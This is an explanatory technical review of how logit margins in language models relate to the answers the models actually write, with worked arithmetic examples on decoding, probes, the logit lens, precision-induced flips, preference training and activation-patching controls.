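# Logit margins and generated output as evidence that a language model has computed a correct answer

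## From hidden state to graded answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next, one small unit at a time. People usually judge such a model by asking it a question and marking its written answer right or wrong. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often look instead at the scores the network gives to possible continuations at the point where it should answer, and check whether the correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. The difference between two such scores is called a margin.

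A model can score the correct answer above a wrong one and still generate a wrong answer. How to interpret this result depends on which wrong answer was used for the comparison, which part of the network the scores came from, and how the scores were turned into text. A sum small enough to do by hand illustrates all three.

### One addition, followed through the model

Before a model processes the prompt "27 + 15 = ", a tokenizer, which is a fixed procedure outside the network, cuts the text into tokens such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and digits. Tokenizers differ in how they cut numbers. The Qwen3 models give every digit its own token, so *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) could match each digit of a sum with one internal state of the model. These models have to produce the answer 42 as two tokens, first "4" and then "2".

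The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, the model Wen and colleagues studied). At each position, every layer computes a result from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's running vector, called the hidden state. The hidden state that matters most here is the one at the answer position, where the next token the model predicts is the first token of the answer.

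In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that models without chat training, given a bare factual question, often opened with a narrating word and gave the answer later. To make responses start with the answer, they put three worked examples before every question. They also required more than 70% of fully correct responses to begin with an accepted answer token, and the eight main models reached 96% or more.

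After the last layer comes the readout. It normalizes the hidden state $h^{(L)}$ (a rescaling) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$z_v = \langle \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(L)}),\, W_U[v] \rangle$$

The number $z_v$ is the token's logit. Anyone who recomputes logits from stored hidden states must normalize exactly once, but common software returns the last hidden state already normalized, so it is easy to normalize it twice. Ruscio and Thompson did this in an earlier version of their study, and the top-scoring token matched the model's own on only 16% to 88% of test records, depending on the model. After the fix, it matched on 96% to 100%.

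Logits have no fixed zero point, since adding 1 to all of them leaves the output as it was. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose that only four tokens have logits worth counting. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
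| "4" | 9 | 66% | 87% | 47% |
| "The" | 8 | 24% | 12% | 29% |
| "3" | 7 | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| "5" | 5 | 1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Logits and probabilities are both worth reporting. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice answering, reports both because when part of the network suppresses an answer, the effect is visible in the answer's logit but may not be in its probability, which may already be near zero. Probabilities can be compared between models whose logits are on different scales, and they measure the answer relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

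A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, here "4". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so this model would open with "The" about one time in four. Temperature divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a $T$ above 1 flattens it, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. With $p = 0.8$ and temperature 1, only "4" and "The" remain, at 73% and 27%.

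The model runs again with the chosen token added to the text. If the model chose "4", the context for the next prediction is "27 + 15 = 4", and the correct next token is "2". The model must then emit a special stop token to end the answer. If it emits "0" instead, the answer becomes 420.

A language model outputs a string, and a parser has to find an answer in it before anyone can grade it. Ruscio and Thompson lowercase the text, strip articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and accept the response if a correct alias appears in it as a whole word. If the correct answer is 42, this rule accepts "The answer is 42", while a strict exact-match rule with no extraction step would reject it. Generation-level evaluation means grading the text a model writes, and its result depends on the model, the decoding rule and the parser.

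### Three margins

The simplest margin compares two tokens. Let $a$ be the first token of the correct answer and $b$ the first token of a chosen wrong answer, the foil. The pairwise margin is

$$M_{\text{pair}} = z_a - z_b$$

A natural foil for 27 + 15 is 32, the result of forgetting to carry. The margin is then $9 - 7 = 2$. Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, so a difference of logits is also a difference of log-probabilities. A margin of 2 therefore makes "4" about 7.4 times as probable as "3" ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

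Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because a well-chosen foil cancels whatever raises both candidates equally. In the sum above, anything that only makes a digit more likely raises "4" and "3" by the same amount and cancels out. The drawback is that the measure also leaves out "The" and the rest of the vocabulary. If the foil were 45, the measure couldn't distinguish the two answers at this position, because 42 and 45 start with the same token.

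The full-vocabulary margin replaces the foil with the strongest competitor, whatever it is:

$$M_{\text{full}} = z_a - \max_{v \neq a} z_v$$

Here the margin is $9 - 8 = 1$, with "The" as the competitor. This margin is closely tied to greedy decoding, under conditions explained in the next section, but it covers only one token. It does not account for what follows "4", and it counts every other token as a competitor, including ones that could begin a correct reply ("The answer is 42", or "Forty-two"). Ruscio and Thompson restrict the competitors to content tokens, those that contain a letter or a digit. This excludes line breaks, though an unrestricted model can still emit one.

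For the whole answer there is the sequence margin. With $x$ as the prompt, $a_1, a_2, \dots$ as the tokens of the correct answer and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ as those of the foil,

$$M_{\text{seq}} = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})$$

The notation $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens, which the experimenter supplies. Under this method, called teacher forcing, the model scores "2" after the context "27 + 15 = 4" whether or not it would have written the "4" itself. If "2" has probability 0.9 after "4" and 0.6 after "3", the sequence margin of 42 over 32 is about 2.4.

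Teacher forcing makes the score repeatable and gives every model the same context, but it also replaces the model's mistakes with the reference tokens before the next token is scored. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, computed full-vocabulary margins this way at every token of the reference answers, and also graded greedily decoded text by exact match. They list as a limitation that such margins do not capture errors that spread once the model continues from its own output. The sequence margin also covers only the two strings being compared, and it does not measure whether the model would stop after "42" unless the sum includes the stop token.

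Summing log-probabilities also tends to penalise long answers, because each further token adds a negative number. Suppose a correct answer has two tokens with log-probability −1 each, and a foil has one token at −1.5. The sum favours the foil (−2 against −1.5), while the average per token favours the correct answer (−1 against −1.5). *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) uses the average. For each question about places on a map, it pairs the correct answer with each of five foils, drawn at random from the correct answers to other questions and matched on relation and answer type where possible. On real place names, before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B preferred the correct answer in 71% of pairs on the training questions, but wrote the correct answer to only 8% of those questions. Chance on the pairs is 50%, and preferring the correct answer to one random foil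 is much easier than generating it. Part of the 71% may also come from a prior preference for certain answers, which needs separate tests.

Some questions have many correct tokens. In one task from *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model completes a sentence about an event that lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17–, where any two-digit ending above 60 is correct. The score is the total probability of the correct endings minus the total probability of the rest. Averaging the logits within each set would give a different quantity. An average of logits gives every token equal weight, including those the model would almost never emit, whereas those tokens add very little to a sum of probabilities.

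### Reading the layers before the last

All these margins use the logits that the model actually produces. Researchers can also apply the readout early. The logit lens takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ of an earlier layer $\ell$ and passes it through the model's own readout, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$z^{(\ell)}_v = \langle \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(\ell)}),\, W_U[v] \rangle$$

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used it on 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to find the earliest layer at which the correct sum ranked first. That layer was never earlier than 23 and was most often 28.

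Any of the token margins can be computed at each layer with the lens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tracked a pairwise margin across the layers of Gemma-2 9B. Every worked example in the prompts gave a sum that was one too high (1+1=3), so the expected answer to 3+3 was 7. The margin, the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, dropped sharply after layer 38, but not when the examples were ordinary sums. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed the full-vocabulary margin at each layer in the same way.

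*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens relies on the assumption that the intermediate state is already in the format the output layer requires, which may not be true. If the answer ranks low at layer 15, it could be absent there or present in a form the readout cannot use yet. The same review notes that the lens gives correlational evidence. A token can rank high at some layer without the later layers using it.

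When the lens finds nothing, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a quantity from hidden states. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) followed this usual order to test whether a model given "2 + 3 * 3 =" computes the 9 on its way to 11. The study first checked whether the intermediate value appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer, then trained a linear probe in case the hidden states encoded the value but it was not among the top logits. Researchers also need to specify what a probe should predict, because the model's output and the true result differ when the model is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained some probes to recover what the model would output for a three-digit sum and others to recover the true result.

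Because a probe is trained, its accuracy may partly reflect patterns the probe itself has learned. Ruscio and Thompson train an identical probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, and compare their main probe with the logit lens and with a fitted mapping from each layer's format to the final layer's. A claim that an answer is "decodable" must therefore specify the method, such as the logit lens at layer 20 or a linear probe with a given training set.

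### Three claims to keep apart

These measurements support three different claims about a correct answer. The answer is *decodable* if a specified readout method can recover it from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it. The output distribution *favours* the answer if it scores higher at the final layer than the alternative it is compared with. The model *writes* the answer if the generated text contains it and passes the grader.

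A final-layer margin shows what the output distribution favours. It applies the model's own readout to the state that readout normally receives, so it describes the next-token predictions but not how they arose. Only a margin read from an earlier layer concerns decodability, although both margins use the same formula.

Trained probes, however, can find information in the last layer that the readout does not express. Wen and colleagues trained a probe on the final hidden state of Qwen3-4B during additions of three ten-digit numbers, and it identified the true digit 94.85% of the time. This shows only that the digit can be decoded, even though the probe reads the last layer. The figure is also weaker evidence here than it sounds, because it includes digits that the model got right anyway. When they replaced the model's digits with the probe's, they corrected 31.73% of the errors.

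Even when the logits favour the correct answer, the decoding rule, later tokens, the stop token or the parser can cause the output to be graded as wrong.

### Why a graded score is worth having

Even when the written answer is what people care about, researchers measure margins, mainly because a right-or-wrong grade changes only when something crosses a threshold. Much research on model internals uses activation patching, which involves running the model on one prompt, storing some of its internal values, pasting them into a run on another prompt, and seeing what changes. Usually many components each contribute a little. If patching one of them lowers a pairwise margin from 4 to 2, it has removed half of the model's preference, but the text may stay the same. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes this case for a task in which the model picks between two names. It argues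 that a patch that cuts the margin by about 50% is a significant result even if almost none of the predictions flip and accuracy barely changes.

Probabilities are also graded, but they respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and that a probability already close to 1 barely moves. Logits suit the architecture better because each layer adds its contribution to the hidden state and, apart from the effect of normalization, that contribution adds directly to the margin.

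The sensitivity of a pairwise margin is also a drawback, because the margin rises whether the correct answer's logit rises or the foil's falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages a model indiscriminately, pushing its predictions towards uniform, can look like an improvement if the model had strongly favoured the foil. They advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers as well as the difference.

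## What the sign and size of a margin imply about the output

Of the three margins, only the full-vocabulary margin determines which token a greedy decoder emits next. Suppose the model computes logits $z_v$ from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. If the correct next token $a$ has a positive full-vocabulary margin in these logits, greedy decoding emits $a$.

If the margin is positive, every other token $u$ has $z_u \le \max_{v \neq a} z_v < z_a$, so $a$ alone has the highest logit and greedy decoding emits it. If the margin is negative, some other token has a higher logit than $a$, and greedy decoding does not emit $a$. If the margin is exactly zero, $a$ shares the highest logit with at least one other token, and the output depends on how the software breaks ties.

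A pairwise margin supports only half of this inference. The full-vocabulary margin is the smallest of all the pairwise margins that $a$ has:

$$M_{\text{full}} = \min_{b \neq a}\,(z_a - z_b)$$

Greedy decoding will not emit $a$ if the pairwise margin of $a$ against even one foil is negative. A positive margin rules out only that foil, so greedy decoding may still emit some other token instead of $a$.

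The result extends to whole answers. If a researcher scores a reference answer by teacher forcing, including the stop token, and finds a positive full-vocabulary margin at every position, greedy decoding will write exactly that answer and stop. It emits the reference's first token, so the model chooses the second token after the same text as in the scoring run, and the margin already computed for that token applies. The same is true of each later token, through the stop token. If some margins are negative, the greedy output first differs from the reference at the first negative one. The smallest margin is therefore more informative about greedy output than the average margin.

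### Near-ties

The proof concerns the logits of the run that produces the text. A second run of the same model on the same prompt can compute slightly different logits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. The outputs differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

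Let $w$ be the winning token in one run, and let $\Delta_v$ be the amount by which token $v$'s logit differs in the other. Leaving exact ties aside, Du and colleagues prove that the winner changes if and only if some token $v$ has

$$\Delta_v - \Delta_w > z_w - z_v$$

If no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$, the left side is at most $2\epsilon$, so the top token cannot change if it leads by more than $2\epsilon$. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives the same bound for classifiers. In TinyLlama-1.1B the typical difference per logit was about 0.026, so a margin of 1 is nearly forty times the typical difference and a margin of 0.01 is less than half of it. TinyLlama's outputs diverged on 59 maths prompts, and on 30 of these the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the measured step.

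Batching can have the same effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when a server processes a request in a batch with others, the matrix multiplications change shape, the hardware adds partial sums in a different order, and the gap between the two leading tokens shifts slightly.

These flips matter when comparing individual items, even if the total score barely changes. In Du and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct switched between right and wrong on 19 of 100 maths problems when the number format changed, but its accuracy only rose from 27% to 28%. It is safer to compare margins and text from the same run, or at least from runs with the same number format and batch size.

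### Five sources of disagreement

The greedy-decoding result covers one token, chosen greedily from the full vocabulary, after the text the model has actually produced. A correct answer can beat its foil and still end in a wrong grade if any of this fails to hold:

- The comparison left out a token with a higher logit.
- The decoder sampled instead of taking the top token.
- The model was continuing a different text from the one the researcher scored.
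- A later token of the answer went wrong.
- The model failed to stop, or the grader failed to recognise a correct answer.

We return to 27 + 15, but now assume that the tokenizer encodes each two-digit number as a single token and that only three tokens have logits high enough to matter.

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 9 | 0.71 |
| "42" (correct) | 8 | 0.26 |
| "41" (foil) | 6 | 0.04 |

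The pairwise margin of 42 over 41 is $8 - 6 = +2$, so the model assigns a higher logit to the right number than to the wrong one. The full-vocabulary margin is $8 - 9 = -1$ because "The" has the highest logit, and greedy decoding emits "The". Both margins correctly describe the same output distribution.

**Sampling.** At temperature $T$ the probability of the correct token depends on its lead over every competitor:

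$$p_a = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{v \neq a} e^{-(z_a - z_v)/T}}$$

If the correct token has only one competitor, the probability of sampling it at temperature $T$ is $1/(1 + e^{-M/T})$, where $M$ is the margin. With a margin of 0.5, sampling produces the correct token 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, while greedy decoding produces it every time. More competitors widen the gap between greedy decoding and sampling. If nine tokens each trail the correct one by 0.5, the full-vocabulary margin is still 0.5 and greedy decoding emits the correct token, but sampling at temperature 1 draws it only 15% of the time.

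For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a full-vocabulary margin $M$, the formula gives a range:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-M/T}} \;\le\; p_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-M/T}}$$

For a given margin, a token's probability is highest when only one competitor has more than negligible probability, and lowest when all the competitors are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a token needs a margin of about 2.9 in the first case and about 14.9 in the second to be 95% likely at temperature 1. Real distributions lie in between, so the margin alone does not determine how often a sampled answer will be correct.

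Temperature does not change the sign of a margin, but it does change the probability of sampling the correct token. As $T$ approaches zero, that probability goes to 1 if the token's full-vocabulary margin is positive and to 0 if it is negative. In the three-token example, a sampler would draw "42" 33% of the time at temperature 2, 26% at temperature 1 and 12% at temperature 0.5. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.5$ would keep only "The", so the model could not open with "42".

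A margin describes only the next token after a particular text. Once the model has emitted "The", it computes new logits for the context "27 + 15 = The", and the earlier margin no longer applies. The model may go on to write "The answer is 42". A negative full-vocabulary margin at the original position therefore rules out one token there, but the output may still be graded correct. In Du and colleagues' results, TinyLlama reached the same final number in both formats on 58% of maths problems but wrote the same tokens throughout on only 41%, so in many cases different text led to the same answer.

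The same mismatch arises when a researcher measures the margin on a bare question but generates the output with a chat template, or when teacher forcing supplies earlier tokens that the model would not have written.

The probability of sampling a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If an answer has ten tokens and each is 95% likely given that the earlier ones are correct, sampling produces the whole answer with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With twenty such tokens, the probability is about 36%. Greedy decoding would still write every token correctly in both cases, because a token with a probability above one half must have the highest logit.

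Greedy decoding can still produce a wrong answer when the correct answer is more probable as a whole. For example, a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits might give "4" a probability of 0.4 and "3" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit. It then gives "2" a probability of 0.9 after "4" and 0.5 after "3", with no other single token as high in either case. The correct answer, 42, has a probability of 0.36 and the foil, 32, has 0.30, so the sequence margin is positive, at about 0.18. Greedy decoding nonetheless picks "3", then "2", and writes the foil. This happens because it chooses the first digit without taking into account the probability of the second, not because a token from outside the two answers ranks highest.

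The greedy-decoding result covers stopping only if the researcher also checks the stop token's margin, and it does not cover the parser used in grading.

### A margin that rises and stays negative

An intervention can change a margin substantially without changing the generated text, as with the patches described earlier. Suppose it raises the full-vocabulary margin from −4 to −1, with only one competing token. The probability of the correct token rises from 1.8% to 27%, but greedy decoding still emits the same wrong token. Repeated sampling would reveal the improvement. Similarly, when a patching study expresses the change as a fraction of some reference gap, 75% of the gap can close while the margin remains negative.

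A logit margin can be measured even when the model answers incorrectly. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) notes this about the logit contrast between the reference answer and a rival token, and tests predictions of how interventions change that contrast. It treats the contrast as separate from answer accuracy and generation quality.

The study picks the rival once, from the high-scoring tokens of the unmodified model, and keeps it fixed through every intervention. If the rival could change, the measure would have a kink wherever one competitor overtook another. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which intervenes on neurons in medical language models, also fixes the rival, so the question and the two options are the same before and after each intervention. It reports the change in margin separately from the change in accuracy.

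Keeping the same foil before and after an intervention makes the margins easier to compare, but a positive margin no longer guarantees that greedy decoding picks the correct token. Suppose the correct token's logit starts at 8, the foil's at 9 and a third token's at 7. An intervention leaves the correct token at 8, lowers the foil to 5 and raises the third token to 9. The margin over the frozen foil rises from −1 to +3, while the full-vocabulary margin is −1 both before and after. Greedy decoding picks the foil before the intervention and the third token afterwards, so it is wrong both times. To find out whether an intervention corrected the output, a researcher has to identify the strongest competitor again afterwards.

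### A rising margin with a less probable answer

A pairwise margin can rise even while the correct answer becomes less probable, provided the foil's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, if both start at a probability of 0.30, and the correct answer drops to 0.20 while the foil drops to 0.02, the margin rises from 0 to about 2.3. All other tokens then have a combined probability of 0.78.

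Ordinary training can widen a margin while making the preferred answer less likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses by widening the log-probability gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's probability during this training "likelihood displacement", and they produced it with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" on one prompt at a time, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect on grading depends on which tokens gain probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes",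 which any grader that ignores capitals and spaces would accept.

The numbers are more extreme for longer responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 preference pairs while training GPT-2 Medium. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and the average for the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, even though the preferred responses had become far less likely.

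The effect can also occur without training. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a record, such as a duration of 12 hours, followed by an update to 18 in the same unit. They then blocked access to the old record. Compared with blocking the same number of irrelevant tokens, this raised the sequence margin of the new value over the old one by 7 to 23 in all eight models. In seven of them, however, the average log-probability of the new value fell, and the margin rose because that of the old value fell further. Six models also lost complete answers because they gave the wrong unit, omitted it or failed to stop, and the margin still favoured the new value in every lost answer.

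The full-vocabulary margin can also rise while the correct token's probability falls. Suppose the correct token is tied with a single competitor, giving it a margin of 0 and a probability of 50%. If nine tokens with logits 0.5 below the correct token's replace that competitor, the margin rises to +0.5 and the probability falls to 15%. Greedy decoding now reliably emits the correct token, but sampling at temperature 1 emits it less often than before.

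An intervention can also raise the correct token's logit while lowering its margin. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) proves this for changes to a hidden state. Leaving normalization aside, a token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row of the output matrix. If the correct token's row is (1, 0) and the foil's is (2, 0), moving the hidden state one unit in the direction of the correct token's row adds 1 to the correct logit and 2 to the foil's, which lowers the margin by 1.

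### What a common shift and the softmax leave intact

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so it should not change a useful measure either. Pairwise and full-vocabulary margins stay the same because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The sequence margin also stays the same, even if the constant differs from one position to the next, because it is a sum of log-probabilities. A single logit does change, which makes it hard to interpret. If the logit of "42" rises from 8 to 10, the model may have become more likely to write 42, or all its logits may have risen by 2. Ratios of logits have the same problem. For example, a ratio of 8 to 6 becomes 18 to 16 when every logit rises by 10.

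The softmax removes this common level but keeps the differences between the logits, and therefore the order of the tokens. The log-probabilities are thus enough to compute every margin in this section, but not to recover the original logits. Since a final-layer margin is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, at temperature 1 it means the same thing in every model, whatever the scale of the model's logits.

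Large differences in logits are hard to see in probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in ten million both look like zero, but their logits differ by 6.9. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the log-probability of the correct answer also levels off once that answer is the model's top choice, while the margin can keep growing.

An experiment's conclusion can depend on whether effects are measured in probability or as a logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched parts of GPT-2 XL during factual recall and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens. In the version that corrupted the input with random noise, the last token had the larger effect when measured in probability (1.74 times that of the middle tokens) but the smaller effect when measured as a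 logit difference (0.77 times).

### Averages over many questions

Papers often report the mean margin over a set of questions, which can be positive even when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose four questions have full-vocabulary margins of +6, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is +0.75, but greedy decoding emits the correct token on only one of the four. If the margins are instead −6, +1, +1 and +1, the mean is −0.75 and three of the four are correct. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the mean also depends on size. The mean can therefore rise with no change in accuracy if the margin grows on a question the model already answered correctly.

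Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, formally separates the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the foil from the mean size of the margin. This share is a win rate against only the chosen foils, so a researcher who wants the first-token accuracy of greedy decoding has to count positive full-vocabulary margins instead. Li also warns that margins computed from log-probabilities can have heavy tails, because a rare token or a long answer can produce an enormous value. The paper suggests reporting the full distribution or using a mean that is robust to outliers.

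The mean is also harder to estimate. By Li's bound, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a mean margin, the number of pairs that is enough grows with the square of the range the margins can span. If the margins lie in an interval of width 2, 738 pairs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.1, but with a width of 20, the bound gives about 73,800 pairs for the same precision.

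Mean margin and accuracy can still rise or fall together. Fan and colleagues found that their modified models had higher mean margins and higher exact-match accuracy than the originals on all eight scientific tasks. However, a higher mean margin does not guarantee higher accuracy. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* makes a similar point, that lowering cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct answers) does not determine whether accuracy goes up or down.

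An average margin does not show how often a model fails or on which prompts. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures performance by the average logit difference between the two names, which was 3.56 for the full model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) graded greedily decoded text on a different set of 300 prompts of the same type and found 79.7% correct. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255.

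## Testing whether a margin comes from computation or from a prior

A positive margin is evidence of computation only if the model would not have preferred that answer regardless of the question. For example, a model might score "42" above "43" after any sum, including "27 + 15 = ", because "42" is the more common token in its training text. This preference would be a prior, meaning one that does not depend on the question.

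Priors and shortcuts can produce a positive margin. In a multiple-choice test, a model that always favours option A has a positive margin on every question whose answer is A. After "Ann is taller than Bob. The taller person is", a model could get a positive margin for "Ann" by repeating the first name in the prompt. The foil can also be too implausible. If the foil for "27 + 15 =" is "banana", a model can get a positive margin just by favouring numbers after an equals sign.

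### Changing the prompt and the foil

The first control is to swap roles by using a second prompt for which the foil is correct and the original answer is wrong. The table gives invented logits for three sums. We again assume that each two-digit number is one token and that no other token scores higher.

| Prompt | "42" | "43" | "44" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 15 = | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 27 + 16 = | 8 | 7 | 6 |
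| 27 + 17 = | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Let $D$ be the logit of "42" minus the logit of "43", subtracted in that order for every prompt. $D$ is +3 for the first sum, where 42 is correct, and +1 for the second, where 43 is correct. Suppose that the model has a fixed preference $c$ for 42 over 43, and that the sum itself shifts the difference by $s$ towards whichever answer is correct. Then

$$D_1 = c + s, \qquad D_2 = c - s$$

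$$c = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2} = 2, \qquad s = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2} = 1$$

The prior contributes two of the three logits in the original margin, and the sum contributes one. This calculation assumes that both sums shift the difference by equal amounts, which may not be true in a real model. If $D$ had been +3 for both prompts, $s$ would have been zero and the margin would not have been evidence of computation.

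*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) required the margin to change sign when the prompt changed. "The victim was examined by the" should lead to a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" to a thing or an event. The margin is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A pair of prompts passes if the margin is positive on the first and negative on the second. The four models tested passed 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs. The paper gives 25% as the random baseline, since both conditions must hold. A model with a strong fixed preference for people would pass none.

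Requiring $D$ to change sign is stricter than requiring it to respond to the input. The model in the table would fail the stricter test for 42 and 43 because $D$ is positive for both sums, even though changing the sum moves its logits in the right direction.

Swapping roles rules out a preference for particular tokens as the explanation, but it may not rule out other shortcuts. A model that repeats the first name is still right when the prompt becomes "Bob is taller than Ann". It is wrong on "Ann is shorter than Bob", where the correct answer is the second name. For the task in which John gives a drink to Mary, Heimersheim and Nanda list changes to the answer and to the name order separately. One makes Mary the giver, which changes the correct answer and keeps the names in the same order. Another reverses the order of the names at the start and leaves the answer unchanged.

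When no natural role-swapped prompt exists, a researcher can measure the same margin on a content-free prompt $x_0$, such as "# + # = ", and subtract it:

$$M_{\text{adjusted}} = M(x) - M(x_0)$$

If the logit for 42 is 2 higher than the logit for 43 on the blank prompt, subtracting that baseline reduces a margin of 3 on the real sum to 1. No prompt is entirely free of content, and another placeholder may give a different baseline, so it is safer to try several and report the spread. The subtraction also misses any shortcut that depends on the text of the question, such as repeating the first name in it, because a blank prompt doesn't contain that text.

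An adjusted margin measures how much the question shifted the model toward the correct answer, but it does not predict the output. If the margin is −1 on the real prompt and −4 on the blank one, the adjusted margin is +3, but the model still gives the foil a higher logit on the real prompt. Any claim about what the model will write has to use the unadjusted margin.

Foils should be of the same type as the correct answer, and several are better than one because each tests a different part of the calculation. For 27 + 15, a model that gets only the last digit right could score 42 above 43 but not above 32, while a model with only a rough sense of size could score 42 above 92 but not above 43. Punzo and colleagues average over hundreds of nouns for a related reason. After "The ship was maneuvered by the", a model may favour "captain" over "lawyer" for reasons unrelated to the difference between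 people and things.

The last control varies the quantity the model has to compute and checks whether its preference changes to match. The table contains three role swaps, one for each pair of sums, and all give $s = 1$, so the logits respond to every sum in the right direction. Greedy decoding still outputs 42 for all three sums and is correct for only one, because the prior for 42 is larger than the effect of the sum.

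A margin that changes with the input may still come from memory. The sum 27 + 15, for example, could easily appear in training data with its answer. Using longer numbers or invented facts makes recall much less likely.

### Activation patching

These controls can show that a margin depends on the input, but not which internal states are responsible. Activation patching can test a particular state, and it takes three runs:

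1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "27 + 15 = ", and the researcher stores its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "27 + 16 = ".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one of its internal values with the stored one.

Each run gets a margin: the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

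$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. Suppose the margin is −5 in the corrupted run, +5 in the clean run and −1 in the patched run. The patch moved the margin by 4 of the 10 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the score is 0.4. But the corrupted prompt's answer still leads by 1, and if it is the top token in the whole vocabulary, greedy decoding still outputs it.

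The recovery needed to reverse the order of the two answers depends on where the margins start:

$$R^{*} = \frac{-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the example, the patch must recover more than 50% of the difference between the corrupted and clean margins to make the margin positive. It must recover more than 10% if the corrupted margin is −1 and the clean margin is +9, and more than 90% if they are −9 and +1.

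Adding a constant to all three margins leaves $R$ unchanged, so $R$ cancels a fixed preference for one of the answers, much as a role swap does. But $R$ also discards the sign of the margins. Margins of +1, +11 and +5 give the same 40% as −5, +5 and −1, although only in the first set does the clean prompt's answer lead in every run. Researchers should therefore report the three margins alongside the percentage.

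The percentage is also unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close, because the denominator is then near zero. Punzo and colleagues used this score to find the components behind their models' choices, but only on pairs that had passed the sign test and whose two margins differed by more than 0.5. Their results therefore describe only how the models succeed.

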